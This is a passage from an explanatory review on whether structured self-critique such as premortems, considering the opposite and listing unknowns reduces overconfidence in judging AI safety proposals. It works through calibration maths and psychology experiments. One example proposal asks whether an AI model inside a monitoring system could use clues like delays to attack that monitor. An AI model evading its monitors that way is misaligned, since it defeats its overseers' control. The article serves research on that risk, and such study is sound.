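# Can structured self-critique reduce overconfidence in judgments of AI safety proposals?

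## Overconfidence, self-critique and how improvement is measured

Structured self-critique is any fixed procedure that makes people look for faults in their own judgment before they settle on it. For example, they might write down reasons an answer could be wrong, or imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Psychologists have studied such procedures since at least 1980, mostly as a remedy for overconfidence, the tendency to be surer of one's answers than one's record justifies. The tendency is widespread. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science, cites an analysis of several hundred studies in which people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points, as when people are 70% confident and right 55% of the time.

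AI safety research, which aims to understand and prevent harm from AI systems, depends on judgments that nobody can quickly check. Researchers pick projects before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, and AI developers decide whether an argument for a system's safety is good enough to act on. Overconfidence about a project wastes effort, and overconfidence about a safety argument could be dangerous. The question is whether structured self-critique improves these judgments.

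Whether self-critique makes a reviewer's judgments better depends on what "better" means. Suppose a reviewer reads ten arguments, each meant to show that some AI system is acceptably safe, and is 80% sure that each one holds. Six hold and four fail. The reviewer is too confident, but most ways of becoming less confident would not make the judgments more useful to anyone.

### Lower confidence, calibration and discrimination

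Write p for the probability that the reviewer gives to an argument, and o for the outcome: 1 if the argument holds, 0 if it fails. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the share of judgments that prove correct, when the difference is positive:

overconfidence = average of p − average of o = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, or 20 points

A negative difference is underconfidence.

Calibration is a stricter standard because it applies at each level of confidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) call a person well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of correct answers at each stated probability equals that probability. People usually fall short. In earlier research that the paper summarises, answers given a probability of 90% were right only about 75% of the time, and answers given with complete certainty were wrong about 20% of the time.

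Discrimination, sometimes called resolution, is the ability to give higher confidence to right judgments than to wrong ones. The reviewer with ten arguments shows no discrimination, because they give 80% to the good and bad arguments alike.

The Brier score combines these qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect judge scores 0, the worst possible judge scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. For the reviewer, each of the six sound arguments contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the four unsound ones contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which averages to 0.28. Saying 50% to everything would have scored better. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "holds" and "fails", and their scores on such questions are twice as large.)

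The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the result:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the arguments being judged. If six in ten are sound, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other two terms require grouping the arguments by the probability they received. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its arguments that are sound, averaged over the groups and weighted by their size. Discrimination is the squared gap between a group's share of sound arguments and the overall share, averaged in the same way.

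In this example, the reviewer's average confidence after self-critique is 60%. The table compares the starting point with three ways the reviewer could reach that average.

| Probabilities given | Average | Overconfidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to all ten | 80% | 20 points | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% to all ten | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% to the six sound, 30% to the four unsound | 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
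| 30% to four of the sound, 80% to the other six | 60% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

Cutting every estimate to 60% removes the overconfidence and makes the reviewer perfectly calibrated on these ten arguments. It also leaves a developer who must decide which arguments to rely on exactly where they were. The reviewer who keeps 80% for the sound arguments and drops the unsound ones to 30% has told the developer something useful, and the score falls to 0.06. Oddly, this reviewer is slightly worse calibrated than at the start: everything rated at 80% held, and nothing rated at 30% did. In the last row the reviewer has found fault with the wrong arguments. Average confidence fell by the same 20 points and overconfidence disappeared, yet the judgments are much worse than before. (Murphy's discrimination term still comes out at 0.11, because it measures how far apart the groups are and ignores which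 group is on top. The damage appears under miscalibration.)

So if an experiment reports only a drop in confidence, or only a drop in overconfidence, its results could fit any of the last three rows.

Measured overconfidence also depends on the confidence scale. Koriat and colleagues had people pick one of two answers and then state a confidence between 50% and 100%. On that scale, "30% likely to hold" becomes "70% sure that it fails". The reviewer who sorted the arguments correctly would then get all ten verdicts right with an average confidence of 76%, and so would be underconfident by 24 points, even though the reviewer's beliefs and Brier score are unchanged. Overconfidence figures from studies that use different scales are therefore not directly comparable.

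Ten arguments would also be too few to measure any of this in practice. Koriat and colleagues found that their indices were extremely unstable when calculated from each person's ten answers, so they pooled the answers of all 68 people. Pooling shows whether a procedure helps a group but gives little evidence about whether a particular reviewer is well calibrated, which readers of that reviewer's report often want to know.

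### Four procedures

In reason generation, people write down reasons for or against an answer before stating their confidence in it. Koriat and colleagues tried this with general-knowledge questions and accepted vague memories and gut feelings as reasons. In a shorter version, they asked only for the best reason against the answer a person had already chosen.

Considering the opposite means asking how one would judge if the answer or the evidence pointed the other way, or why the opposite might be true. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed it as a cure for several biases that they traced to the same cause, a failure to think about possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs.

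Considering the unknowns means listing missing information that would change one's confidence. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues introduced the technique in *Known Unknowns* (2015). They point out that a missing fact may favour either side, so noticing it should pull a judgment towards the middle rather than towards the rival answer.

In a premortem, team members assume that their plan has already failed and explain what went wrong. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts this with an ordinary critique session, in which they discuss what might go wrong. Klein also wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to voice them during planning, when many keep quiet.

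These procedures prescribe a specific way of thinking, whereas telling people to be careful or unbiased leaves them to work out how. Lord and colleagues compared the two approaches using people with strong views on the death penalty, who read studies of whether it deters murder. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) quotes the instructions. Some participants were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The first group still favoured the studies that agreed with them, but the second did not. Stafford concludes that the participants had wanted the truth but lacked a method for finding it.

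A procedure can still suggest to participants that the experimenter expects less confidence. Someone who has to list only reasons against an answer may infer this and lower every estimate, as in the table row where every answer gets 60%. To rule that out, an experimenter has to measure discrimination or accuracy as well as confidence.

Different procedures may also affect different measures. Walters and colleagues argue that people who look for evidence against their answer will sometimes find that the other side is stronger and switch, so they should get more answers right as well as become less confident. They expect listing unknowns to reduce misplaced confidence without changing people's answers. Listing unknowns could still improve discrimination if a reviewer found more of them behind weak arguments than behind strong ones.

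### Why confidence in safety work is hard to score

Everything in the table depends on knowing which six arguments held up. Checking correctness is easy for trivia questions, but it is most of the difficulty in judging AI safety proposals.

A safety proposal is a plan for research or for a technique meant to make AI systems safer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well AI models judge such plans, notes that the choice between proposals matters because a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time. Baig and colleagues showed researchers proposals that set out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach. One proposed finding out whether an AI model working inside a monitoring system can pick up clues, such as delays, that would help it attack that system. A reviewer of this plan has to guess whether the experiment would give a clear answer and whether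 the answer would be worth having.

A safety argument is a chain of claims and evidence meant to show that a system or method is acceptably safe. Its most developed form is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain first introduced safety cases formally for its nuclear industry in 1965, and leading AI developers now include them in their safety policies. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an example whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim is supported by two others, which also need support. The first is that the system would not make conventional cyberattacks more effective, and the second is that it creates no risk of novel ones.

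Small errors of confidence compound quickly in a structure like this. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for a fragment with seven necessary and independent components, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. A reviewer who could justify only 95% confidence in each would have about 70% confidence in the whole. Such errors matter less when an argument has several independent lines of support for the same claim.

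Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster to explain what it would mean for such a confidence figure to be right. If the forecaster's past predictions of sun were wrong one time in 20, and the past is a fair guide, then 95% is the right confidence to attach to the next one. Reviewers of AI safety arguments have no comparable record, and it is hard to see how they would build one.

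Slow feedback is part of the problem. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that doctors diagnosing pneumonia were right only about 20% of the time when they were 80% sure, while American weather forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated. It attributes the difference to feedback, since forecasters often learn within hours whether they were right. A safety researcher may wait years to learn whether a proposal was good, and an argument about systems that do not exist yet still cannot be checked against outcomes.

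Some judgments of safety arguments can never be checked against outcomes. If a developer rejects a safety argument and shelves the system, nobody finds out whether the system would have been safe. If the developer accepts the argument and nothing bad happens, the argument could still be a bad one with a true conclusion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that developers cannot test an advanced AI system by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty, and nobody can directly check their judgment of how much the proxies reveal. In most sciences later work exposes earlier mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer might release a dangerous AI system before anyone found the mistake.

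Experts can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement shouldn't be treated as the truth. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show how unreliable scientific judgment can be before the decisive experiments are done. Reviewers in one field also share assumptions and methods, so ten who agree may amount to far fewer than ten independent opinions.

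Studies of self-critique and of AI safety review therefore fall back on substitutes for the truth:

- Known answers. The material can be trivia, or problems that a specialist can check and the participants cannot. Scoring is clean, but the task may have little in common with judging a research plan.
- Planted flaws. An experimenter hides errors in a sound piece of work and counts how many the reviewers find. The experimenter also decides how common errors are, which affects any measure of calibration, and a reviewer who finds a genuine flaw that nobody planted may lose marks for it.
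- Later replication. Reviewers predict whether a published result will hold up, or how a finished project turned out, without having seen the answer. This is closest to real research judgment, though it works only for claims that someone can test again.
- Expert agreement. The reviewer's verdict counts as correct if experienced researchers share it. Baig and colleagues had to rely on this for their proposals, even though the researchers themselves often disagreed.

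Expert agreement is the easiest of these to apply to real safety proposals, but it can hide the improvement that matters. If a panel of experts passed eight of the ten arguments above, including two of the four bad ones, the original reviewer, who gave every argument 80%, would show no overconfidence when scored against the panel and would get a Brier score of 0.16. The reviewer who correctly marked down all four bad arguments would get 0.14, which is barely better, and would appear underconfident by 20 points.

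## Experiments with questions that have known answers

The classic study of self-critique, published by Koriat and colleagues in 1980, used trivia questions. Researchers often cite it as evidence that thinking of contrary reasons reduces overconfidence, but only one of its two experiments found a large effect.

### Listing reasons for and against

In the first experiment, student volunteers at the University of Oregon answered questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, each person simply picked an answer and stated their confidence. For ten more, they filled in a grid before choosing, with separate cells for the reasons for and against each answer. They rated the strength of every reason from 1 to 7. They spent about three minutes on each question.

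Among the 68 people in the analysis, overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. Average confidence dropped by 2.3 points, from 72.0% to 69.7%, while the share of correct answers rose by 4.0 points, from 62.9% to 66.9%. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from better answers, but the rise in correct answers was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. The falls in confidence and overconfidence were statistically significant.

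The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so the starting score was hardly better than that. By Murphy's formula, about a third of the gain came from a smaller uncertainty term. The outcome being predicted is whether a person's own answer was right, so this term shrinks as people answer more questions correctly. A little under half of the gain came from better calibration, and the remaining quarter from better discrimination. Only the calibration part was significant on its own. The overconfidence that was left was mostly in answers that people gave with 90% or 100% confidence.

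In an earlier study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 12 people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions, which cut overconfidence from 6.3 points to 2.0. Listing reasons worked about as well, even though participants weren't told how they had scored.

Koriat and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out which part of the procedure was responsible. In it, 200 people answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and 30 more with a shorter exercise. After choosing an answer and before stating their confidence, 66 of them wrote the best reason supporting it, 66 wrote the best reason against it, and 68 wrote one of each.

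Writing supporting reasons had no effect, presumably because people think of them anyway. With contradicting reasons, overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2, which was not significant. The only significant change was in miscalibration, which fell from 0.015 to 0.009. Miscalibration fell by the same amount in the group that wrote both kinds of reason, from 0.012 to 0.006, but not significantly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that one contrary reason works better than a balanced pair. The three groups' overconfidence had also differed by up to 3 points on the first 30 questions, when they all had the same instructions, which is more than the 2.2-point drop with contradicting reasons.

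Many people found it hard to argue against an answer they had just chosen. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons, despite a one-line instruction to criticise themselves. The researchers report that the improvement in calibration remained when these people were included.

The researchers had expected a balanced pair to work, since supporting reasons did no harm and contradicting reasons did some good. When they read the responses, they found that the contrary reason was seldom independent of the supporting one. Often it only qualified that reason or expressed some doubt about it. They suggest that writing down even one supporting reason may fix attention on the chosen answer, unless people then look for every contrary reason, as participants did in the first experiment. To test whether choosing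 first mattered, they had another 44 people write a reason for each answer before choosing. Calibration did not improve in this group either, though its members may have chosen privately before they started writing.

In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason in favour of the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but had zero correlation with the strength of contrary reasons. Koriat and colleagues infer that having to look for contrary reasons makes people less confident in general, but that they still decide how sure to be of a particular answer from the evidence supporting it. If so, the exercise would improve calibration but do little for discrimination. A reviewer could write a strong objection to one proposal and a weak objection to another, and lower their confidence in both by the same amount.

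### Listing what one does not know

Walters and colleagues compared giving contrary reasons with their own technique, considering the unknowns. In their Study 2, 254 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight questions with four options each, such as which of four cars had the largest engine. One group wrote two reasons supporting options they had rejected. Another group wrote two pieces of missing information that would have helped, such as whether a Mitsubishi Lancer was a saloon or an SUV. A third group had no prompt.

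Study 3 used two-option questions drawn at random from a pool of 778,169 covering nine subjects, so that nobody could have picked unusually tricky ones. The final sample was 250 people from an online panel. Each answered ten questions without a prompt and ten with one of the two prompts.

The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Experiment and prompt | Correct (%) | Confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Standardised fall in overconfidence |
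|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat, Experiment 1: all reasons, both answers | 62.9 → 66.9 | 72.0 → 69.7* | 9.1 → 2.8* | 0.29 |
| Koriat, Experiment 2: one supporting reason | 62.4 → 62.2 | 72.2 → 71.6 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.03 |
| Koriat, Experiment 2: one contradicting reason | 63.8 → 65.3 | 71.3 → 70.4 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.16 |
| Koriat, Experiment 2: one of each | 64.5 → 64.6 | 71.2 → 70.3 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.07 |
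| Walters, Study 2: the alternative | 37.6 → 44.2* | 61.1 → 61.4 | 23.5 → 17.2 | 0.28 |
| Walters, Study 2: the unknowns | 37.6 → 41.3 | 61.1 → 56.8* | 23.5 → 15.5* | 0.40 |
| Walters, Study 3: the alternative | 63.5 → 62.6 | 68.0 → 66.0* | 4.5 → 3.4 | below 0.09 |
| Walters, Study 3: the unknowns | 62.3 → 62.0 | 67.8 → 62.8* | 5.5 → 0.8* | 0.25 |

The last column gives the fall in overconfidence in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. Study 2 compared separate groups, so its figure uses the standard deviation across people. The other rows use the standard deviation of individuals' changes, so their figures are only roughly comparable with Study 2's. By the usual conventions, all of these effects are small or between small and medium.

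In Study 2, considering the alternative raised the share of correct answers by 6.6 points and left confidence where it was, so some people do seem to have switched to a better answer, as Walters and colleagues expected. In Study 3 the same prompt lowered confidence by 2 points and did nothing for accuracy. The hope that contrary reasons lead people to better answers therefore rests on one significant result in four attempts. (Walters and colleagues also overstate the 1980 result, giving the share correct after listing reasons as 69.7%. That figure is the average confidence, and the share correct was 66.9%.)

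The unknowns prompt was more consistent, cutting confidence by 4.3 points in Study 2 and 5.0 points in Study 3. The 8-point drop in overconfidence in Study 2 somewhat overstates its effect, because almost half of the drop came from a rise in correct answers that was not significant and that the theory does not predict. The unknowns prompt also did not clearly reduce overconfidence more than the alternative prompt did. In Study 3, the unknowns prompt reduced it by 4.7 points and the alternative prompt by 1.1 points, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.16).

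Walters and colleagues also tested whether the unknowns prompt makes people less confident about everything. They divided the topics in Study 3 into four where people were overconfident, such as the calories in foods, and five where they were well calibrated or underconfident, such as the populations of American states. To avoid mistaking chance fluctuations for an effect, they used one part of the sample to classify the topics and another to measure the change. On the overconfident topics, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the others, underconfidence rose from 2.6 points to 3.9, which was not a significant change. The difference in effect between the two groups of topics narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063), so the evidence that the prompt is selective is encouraging but weak. The alternative prompt had no clear effect on either group.

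A prompt that identifies the right subjects may still fail to identify the wrong answers within them, and Study 1 gives some reason to suspect this. In that study, 134 students at the University of Colorado Boulder listed their thoughts about three questions and later rated how far each thought concerned something unknown. For each step towards the unknown on a seven-point scale, a student's confidence in their answer to a question was 3.7 points lower, but they were slightly more likely to be right, by 3.3 points. Students therefore tended to be less confident when they were more likely to be right, which is the opposite of discrimination. Walters and colleagues had not predicted this, and with only three questions, it could come from a single unfamiliar one that most students guessed correctly.

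Walters and colleagues also expect the prompt to work only for people with enough expertise to recognise what is missing. An analyst asked in 2002 whether Iraq had nuclear weapons might have forgotten to consider whether it had enriched uranium, and the prompt could have reminded them. An analyst who did not know that such weapons need enriched uranium would not have listed it.

### Later tests

Researchers later had trouble repeating the 1980 result. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) cites two studies that failed to do so: *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1982), in which people judged future events, and a 1992 study by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka. Fischhoff had also worked on the original experiments. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), giving reasons for possible failure did not improve lawyers' calibration either.

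Stephen Hoch's 1985 study, in which MBA students predicted the results of their own job searches, is the usual example on the other side. *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) lists it among the experiments in which considering other possibilities made judgments more accurate. Job searches are a more realistic subject than the Sabines, but people may generally be too hopeful about them. If so, anything that lowered every forecast would improve accuracy on average, whether or not the students recognized which of their hopes were unrealistic.

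Sieck and colleagues thought people become overconfident because they choose the answer that feels more familiar, build an explanation of why it is true, and never do the same for the other answer. In their view, asking for reasons for and against does not fix this, partly because people do not store knowledge that way. So the researchers had people judge each answer separately, as if it were the only one given.

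Someone might give one answer a 90% chance of being true and the other 30%. Exactly one is correct, so the researchers converted the ratings into a single confidence by dividing the first by the total:

confidence = 90 / (90 + 30) = 75%

An experiment with 184 students at Ohio State University tested the effect of judging the answers separately, using 30 questions about personal finance. This lowered both confidence and overconfidence but did not change how many questions people got right. In a second experiment with 141 students, some also had to assume that each answer was true and explain why. Their overconfidence fell further, and on some questions they became underconfident.

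This experiment comes closer than the others to showing better discrimination. Half of the questions had a plausible wrong answer, which made them harder, and half had an implausible one. Students who stated their confidence in the ordinary way were almost as sure on the harder questions as on the easier ones, with a standardised difference of 0.15. When students chose an answer and then judged each option separately, the difference was 0.67, about the same as the difference in how often they were right. These differences were smaller in the second experiment, at 0.03 for the ordinary method, 0.13 for separate judgments and 0.40 with explanations, and the pattern was not statistically significant.

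Some of the fall in confidence could come from the arithmetic, because Sieck and colleagues measured confidence differently in the groups they compared. The ordinary group stated its confidence directly, whereas the researchers calculated the other groups' confidence from two ratings. This calculation can raise confidence (ratings of 60% and 20% become 75%), but it lowers confidence whenever people find both answers fairly believable.

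Hu and Simmons found the same problem in research on another seemingly promising technique. In a belief distribution, people divide 100% among all the possible outcomes, such as the numbers of points a football team might score. This makes them consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. Earlier experiments had found that it widened people's ranges of likely answers, which suggested that they had become less sure. But those experiments compared ranges that researchers calculated from belief distributions with ranges that people stated directly. Someone faced with a row of boxes may put a little probability in each, even in the ones they consider impossible, which can widen the calculated range.

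Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments in which everyone answered the same questions about confidence. Participants predicted the results of sports games or the preferences of other people in the survey. In most of the experiments, some then made a belief distribution while a control group did not. The exercise usually raised confidence, although the researchers had expected it to reduce it. In five of the experiments it significantly raised people's estimates of their chance of being right, by about 4 to 5 points, roughly as much as listing unknowns had lowered confidence in the earlier studies. People were already badly overconfident. In one experiment they put their chance of being close to the correct score at 60.5% but were close only 37.7% of the time. The exercise did not meaningfully change how well confidence tracked accuracy.

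Most people had put the bulk of the probability near their original prediction, and seeing it there seems to have reassured them. When participants in a follow-up explained why they had become more confident, most said the exercise had made their prediction look more likely or the alternatives less plausible. Many of those who had become less confident said they had noticed outcomes they had not considered. The suspicion about the boxes also proved correct. In two experiments, some people marked which outcomes were possible before making a belief distribution, and over 60% of them gave some probability to outcomes they had left unmarked.

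Hu and Simmons also tried gentler versions. Merely marking which outcomes were possible slightly reduced one measure of confidence in one experiment and had no effect in two others. They conclude that considering other outcomes is not enough, and that an exercise may have to convince people that those outcomes are more likely than they had thought. They recruited members of the public online, so experts might respond differently.

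### Averaging two estimates

The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed a different use of self-critique in 2009. A person first estimates something, such as the year of a historical event. The person then assumes the estimate is wrong, thinks of reasons why, considers whether it was too high or too low, and makes a second estimate on that basis. The final answer is the average of the two.

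Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For any two estimates,

squared error of the average = average of the squared errors − (half the gap between the estimates)²

Suppose the event happened in 1800, and the person first says 1780 and then 1830. The squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. Half the gap between the estimates is 25 years, and its square is 625. Subtracting 625 from 650 gives 25, the squared error of the average estimate, 1805, which is five years off. The second estimate was worse than the first, but averaging the two still reduced the error. This works whenever the second estimate errs in the opposite direction and is less than three times as far off as the first.

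Without self-critique, people might repeat their first estimate with a small change, and averaging the two would then barely help. If the critique pushes the second estimate too far, averaging does harm. A second estimate of 1900, for example, would move the average to 1840, which is worse than the original answer. The same formula applies to probabilities and the Brier score, so a reviewer could in principle average a first judgment of a safety argument with a self-critical one.

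The method is meant to improve the estimate, and it does not necessarily make people less sure of it. In two of their experiments, Hu and Simmons asked people for a best, second-best and third-best guess, expecting this to show them how many answers were possible. Confidence ratings for the first guess went up in both. In one, people also raised their estimate of its chance of being right by 4 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Herzog and Hertwig's method requires people to criticise their first guess, which these people had not done, but their reaction shows that producing more answers does not by itself make people less confident.

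### Why confidence runs too high

If people are overconfident because they neglect contrary evidence, writing contrary reasons should reduce overconfidence, and writing supporting reasons or trying harder should not. The 1980 experiments fit this explanation fairly well, although pairing a supporting reason with a contrary one should have helped more than it did, and the later failures count against it. The explanation also implies that stronger contrary reasons should lower confidence more, but the correlation between their strength and confidence was zero.

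If people neglect what they do not know, listing unknowns should lower their confidence without changing their answers, and the drop should be largest where they have overlooked the most. The results of Study 3 fit this pattern. In Study 1, the balance of evidence for and against the chosen answer explained only 2% of the differences in confidence between people, and adding ratings of how much was unknown raised this to 15%. People could neglect both the alternatives and the unknowns, and Walters and colleagues suggest that considering both might work better than considering either alone.

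A more sceptical view is that much of the overconfidence in these experiments comes from the choice of questions. Quiz writers tend to favour questions with surprising answers. For example, someone who assumes that warmer cities lie further south will wrongly place Rome south of New York, although that assumption usually works. Confidence that suits ordinary questions will then look excessive on a quiz. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this by collecting results from 130 sets of two-option questions. In 95 sets, the experimenters had selected the questions or had not clearly described a random method. In the other 35, they had drawn questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but average overconfidence was 9 points in the first and 1 point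 in the second.

The random sets were also easier, and people tend to look more overconfident on hard questions. When Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets, on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 for the random ones. Selection therefore explains some of the overconfidence, but not all of it.

Some of what remains could be statistical. On a scale that runs from 50% to 100%, someone who is purely guessing can only err upwards when stating their confidence. On hard questions, where people often guess, these errors add up to apparent overconfidence. Luck on a particular quiz also has an effect. Among people who are always 75% confident and who get 75% of questions right in the long run, those who happen to get 70% will look overconfident by 5 points, and those who get 80% will look underconfident by 5. When Juslin and colleagues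 corrected some of their data for these two effects, the link between difficulty and overconfidence almost disappeared.

These distortions can't explain why a prompt changes confidence when people answer comparable questions with and without it, because they are present both times, but they do affect whether the change is an improvement. The untreated overconfidence in the first 1980 experiment, 9.1 points, is consistent with what Juslin and colleagues found for selected questions. The 4.5 to 5.5 points in Study 3 are close to their figure for hard questions drawn at random. If tricky questions cause most of the overconfidence, people who learn to lower their confidence on a quiz will become underconfident about everything else. It therefore matters whether the unknowns prompt leaves confidence unchanged in subjects where people are already well calibrated, and one experiment with a borderline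 result can't settle that.

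## Experiments on judging arguments and plans

People who judge an argument or a plan often care a great deal about the answer, whereas few people mind how a trivia question turns out, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. A reviewer may have defended one side of a dispute for years, and a plan's author usually wants it to go ahead. To improve judgments of safety proposals, self-critique has to work on people with preferences like these.

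### Arguments that people disagree with

People criticise some arguments thoroughly without being prompted. For *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith surveyed students at the University of Michigan about their opinions. Four to six weeks later, 54 of them rated the strength of two short arguments, one for each side, on each of seven issues, such as the death penalty and adoption by gay and lesbian couples. One argument for abolishing the death penalty was that courts might sentence innocent people to death. A computer timed how long the students spent on each argument, and afterwards they listed every thought that came to mind about each conclusion.

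In this experiment and a second one, people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, tried harder to refute them and rated them weaker. Edwards and Smith infer that people largely accept an argument that fits their beliefs, but search their memory for ways to undermine one that doesn't, and count whatever they find against it. The simpler explanation that people know more facts favouring their own side doesn't fit the results well, because they should then have had about as much to say about the arguments they liked. The researchers had also picked issues on which supporters and opponents said they knew about the same amount.

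It can be reasonable to treat an unwelcome argument as weak, since good evidence against a conclusion is some reason to suspect a flaw in any argument for it. But people check arguments less carefully when they like the conclusion, so they miss more flaws. A reviewer who doubts a safety technique will probably find its weaknesses without help, so a prompt to look for them is more useful to a reviewer who hopes the technique works. Telling both to think critically might even make their judgments worse, if they spend the extra effort on arguments they already dislike.

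### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite targets this imbalance by asking people to hold evidence they like to the standard they apply to evidence they dislike. In 1979, Lord and two other psychologists gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. As Edwards and Smith recount, each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and the two sides moved further apart.

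The 1984 experiment on the death penalty showed that telling people to consider the opposite could remove this bias. A second experiment tested whether the same approach would work when people had to check an impression of someone's personality, such as that the person was an extravert, by choosing which questions to ask them. The usual mistake is to choose questions that invite answers fitting the impression, such as "What do you enjoy about parties?" for a supposed extravert.

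Lord and colleagues either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility harder to overlook. In both experiments, these prompts reduced the bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The comparison helps rule out the possibility that people were just trying to please the experimenter, since a request to be unbiased makes the experimenter's wishes at least as obvious.

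Neither experiment measured calibration. The death penalty experiment measured how convincing people found each study and whether their opinions moved apart, and the personality experiment measured which questions people chose. Someone could rate both death penalty studies even-handedly and still be wrong about whether the death penalty deters murder. If one study was better than the other, rating them equally convincing would also be an error.

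*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment by Schuette and Fazio that used the same kind of evidence. Some participants expected the researchers to compare their judgments with those of a panel of experts, and expected to have to justify them to other participants. They showed no bias towards evidence they agreed with, although nobody had given them a procedure to follow. Accountability may therefore have some of the same effect as self-critique. Stafford's conclusion that people want the truth and only lack a method is also too simple.

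Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) did check whether thinking about opposites leads people to the right answer, in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*. They used a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and have to discover the rule behind them. They propose other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter tells them whether each set fits. The rule is any three ascending numbers, but most people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. They then test sets like 12, 14 and 16, which fit both their guess and the real rule, so they don't find out that they are wrong. Only about 20% name the correct rule at the first attempt.

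Branchini and colleagues asked one group to list the properties of the numbers 2, 4 and 6. A second group also wrote down the opposite of each property and used those opposites to invent new sets. A third group got no prompt. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate. People who did so returned to the same guess less often and were more likely to notice that the direction of the numbers mattered, though they did not test more sets.

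Wason designed the puzzle so that looking for confirmation fails, which makes it an unusually favourable test. The result also depends heavily on finding the right opposite. Branchini and colleagues describe experiments by Gale and Ball in which people saw one example that fitted the rule and one that broke it. About 75% solved the puzzle when the example that broke it was 6, 4, 2, which reverses the direction, but only about 20% did when it was 4, 4, 4. Telling people in general terms to try to disprove their guess had not helped with the original puzzle. By analogy, a reviewer who imagines the opposite of a minor claim in a safety argument, but never questions the claim that the rest depends on, may gain very little.

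The evidence on opinions is weaker than its reputation suggests. Lord and colleagues split 150 participants among several conditions in two experiments. A related technique failed to replicate in larger samples. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that explaining step by step how a policy would work made people's political views more moderate, presumably because they discovered how little they knew. (Fernbach also helped develop the unknowns prompt.) *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three attempts to replicate this, with 306, 405 and 343 people and the analysis fixed in advance. None reproduced the key effects.

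### Explaining more than one outcome

A death-penalty study either finds deterrence or doesn't, but a research project can turn out in many ways, and the opposite of the expected outcome may not be obvious. Hirt and Markman asked whether considering any other outcome would be enough to reduce bias. They started from explanation bias, the well-established finding that when people explain why something might happen, they come to think it more likely, even though they know the event is hypothetical. Someone who writes a research proposal explains at length why a project might succeed.

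In one of their studies, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams competing in a division of the American major leagues in 1993. People who explained nothing gave the Montreal Expos an average 46% chance of winning it. Those who first imagined that the Expos had won, and explained why, gave them 69%. The remaining participants explained an Expos win and then a win by another team:

| Teams whose win people explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
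|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

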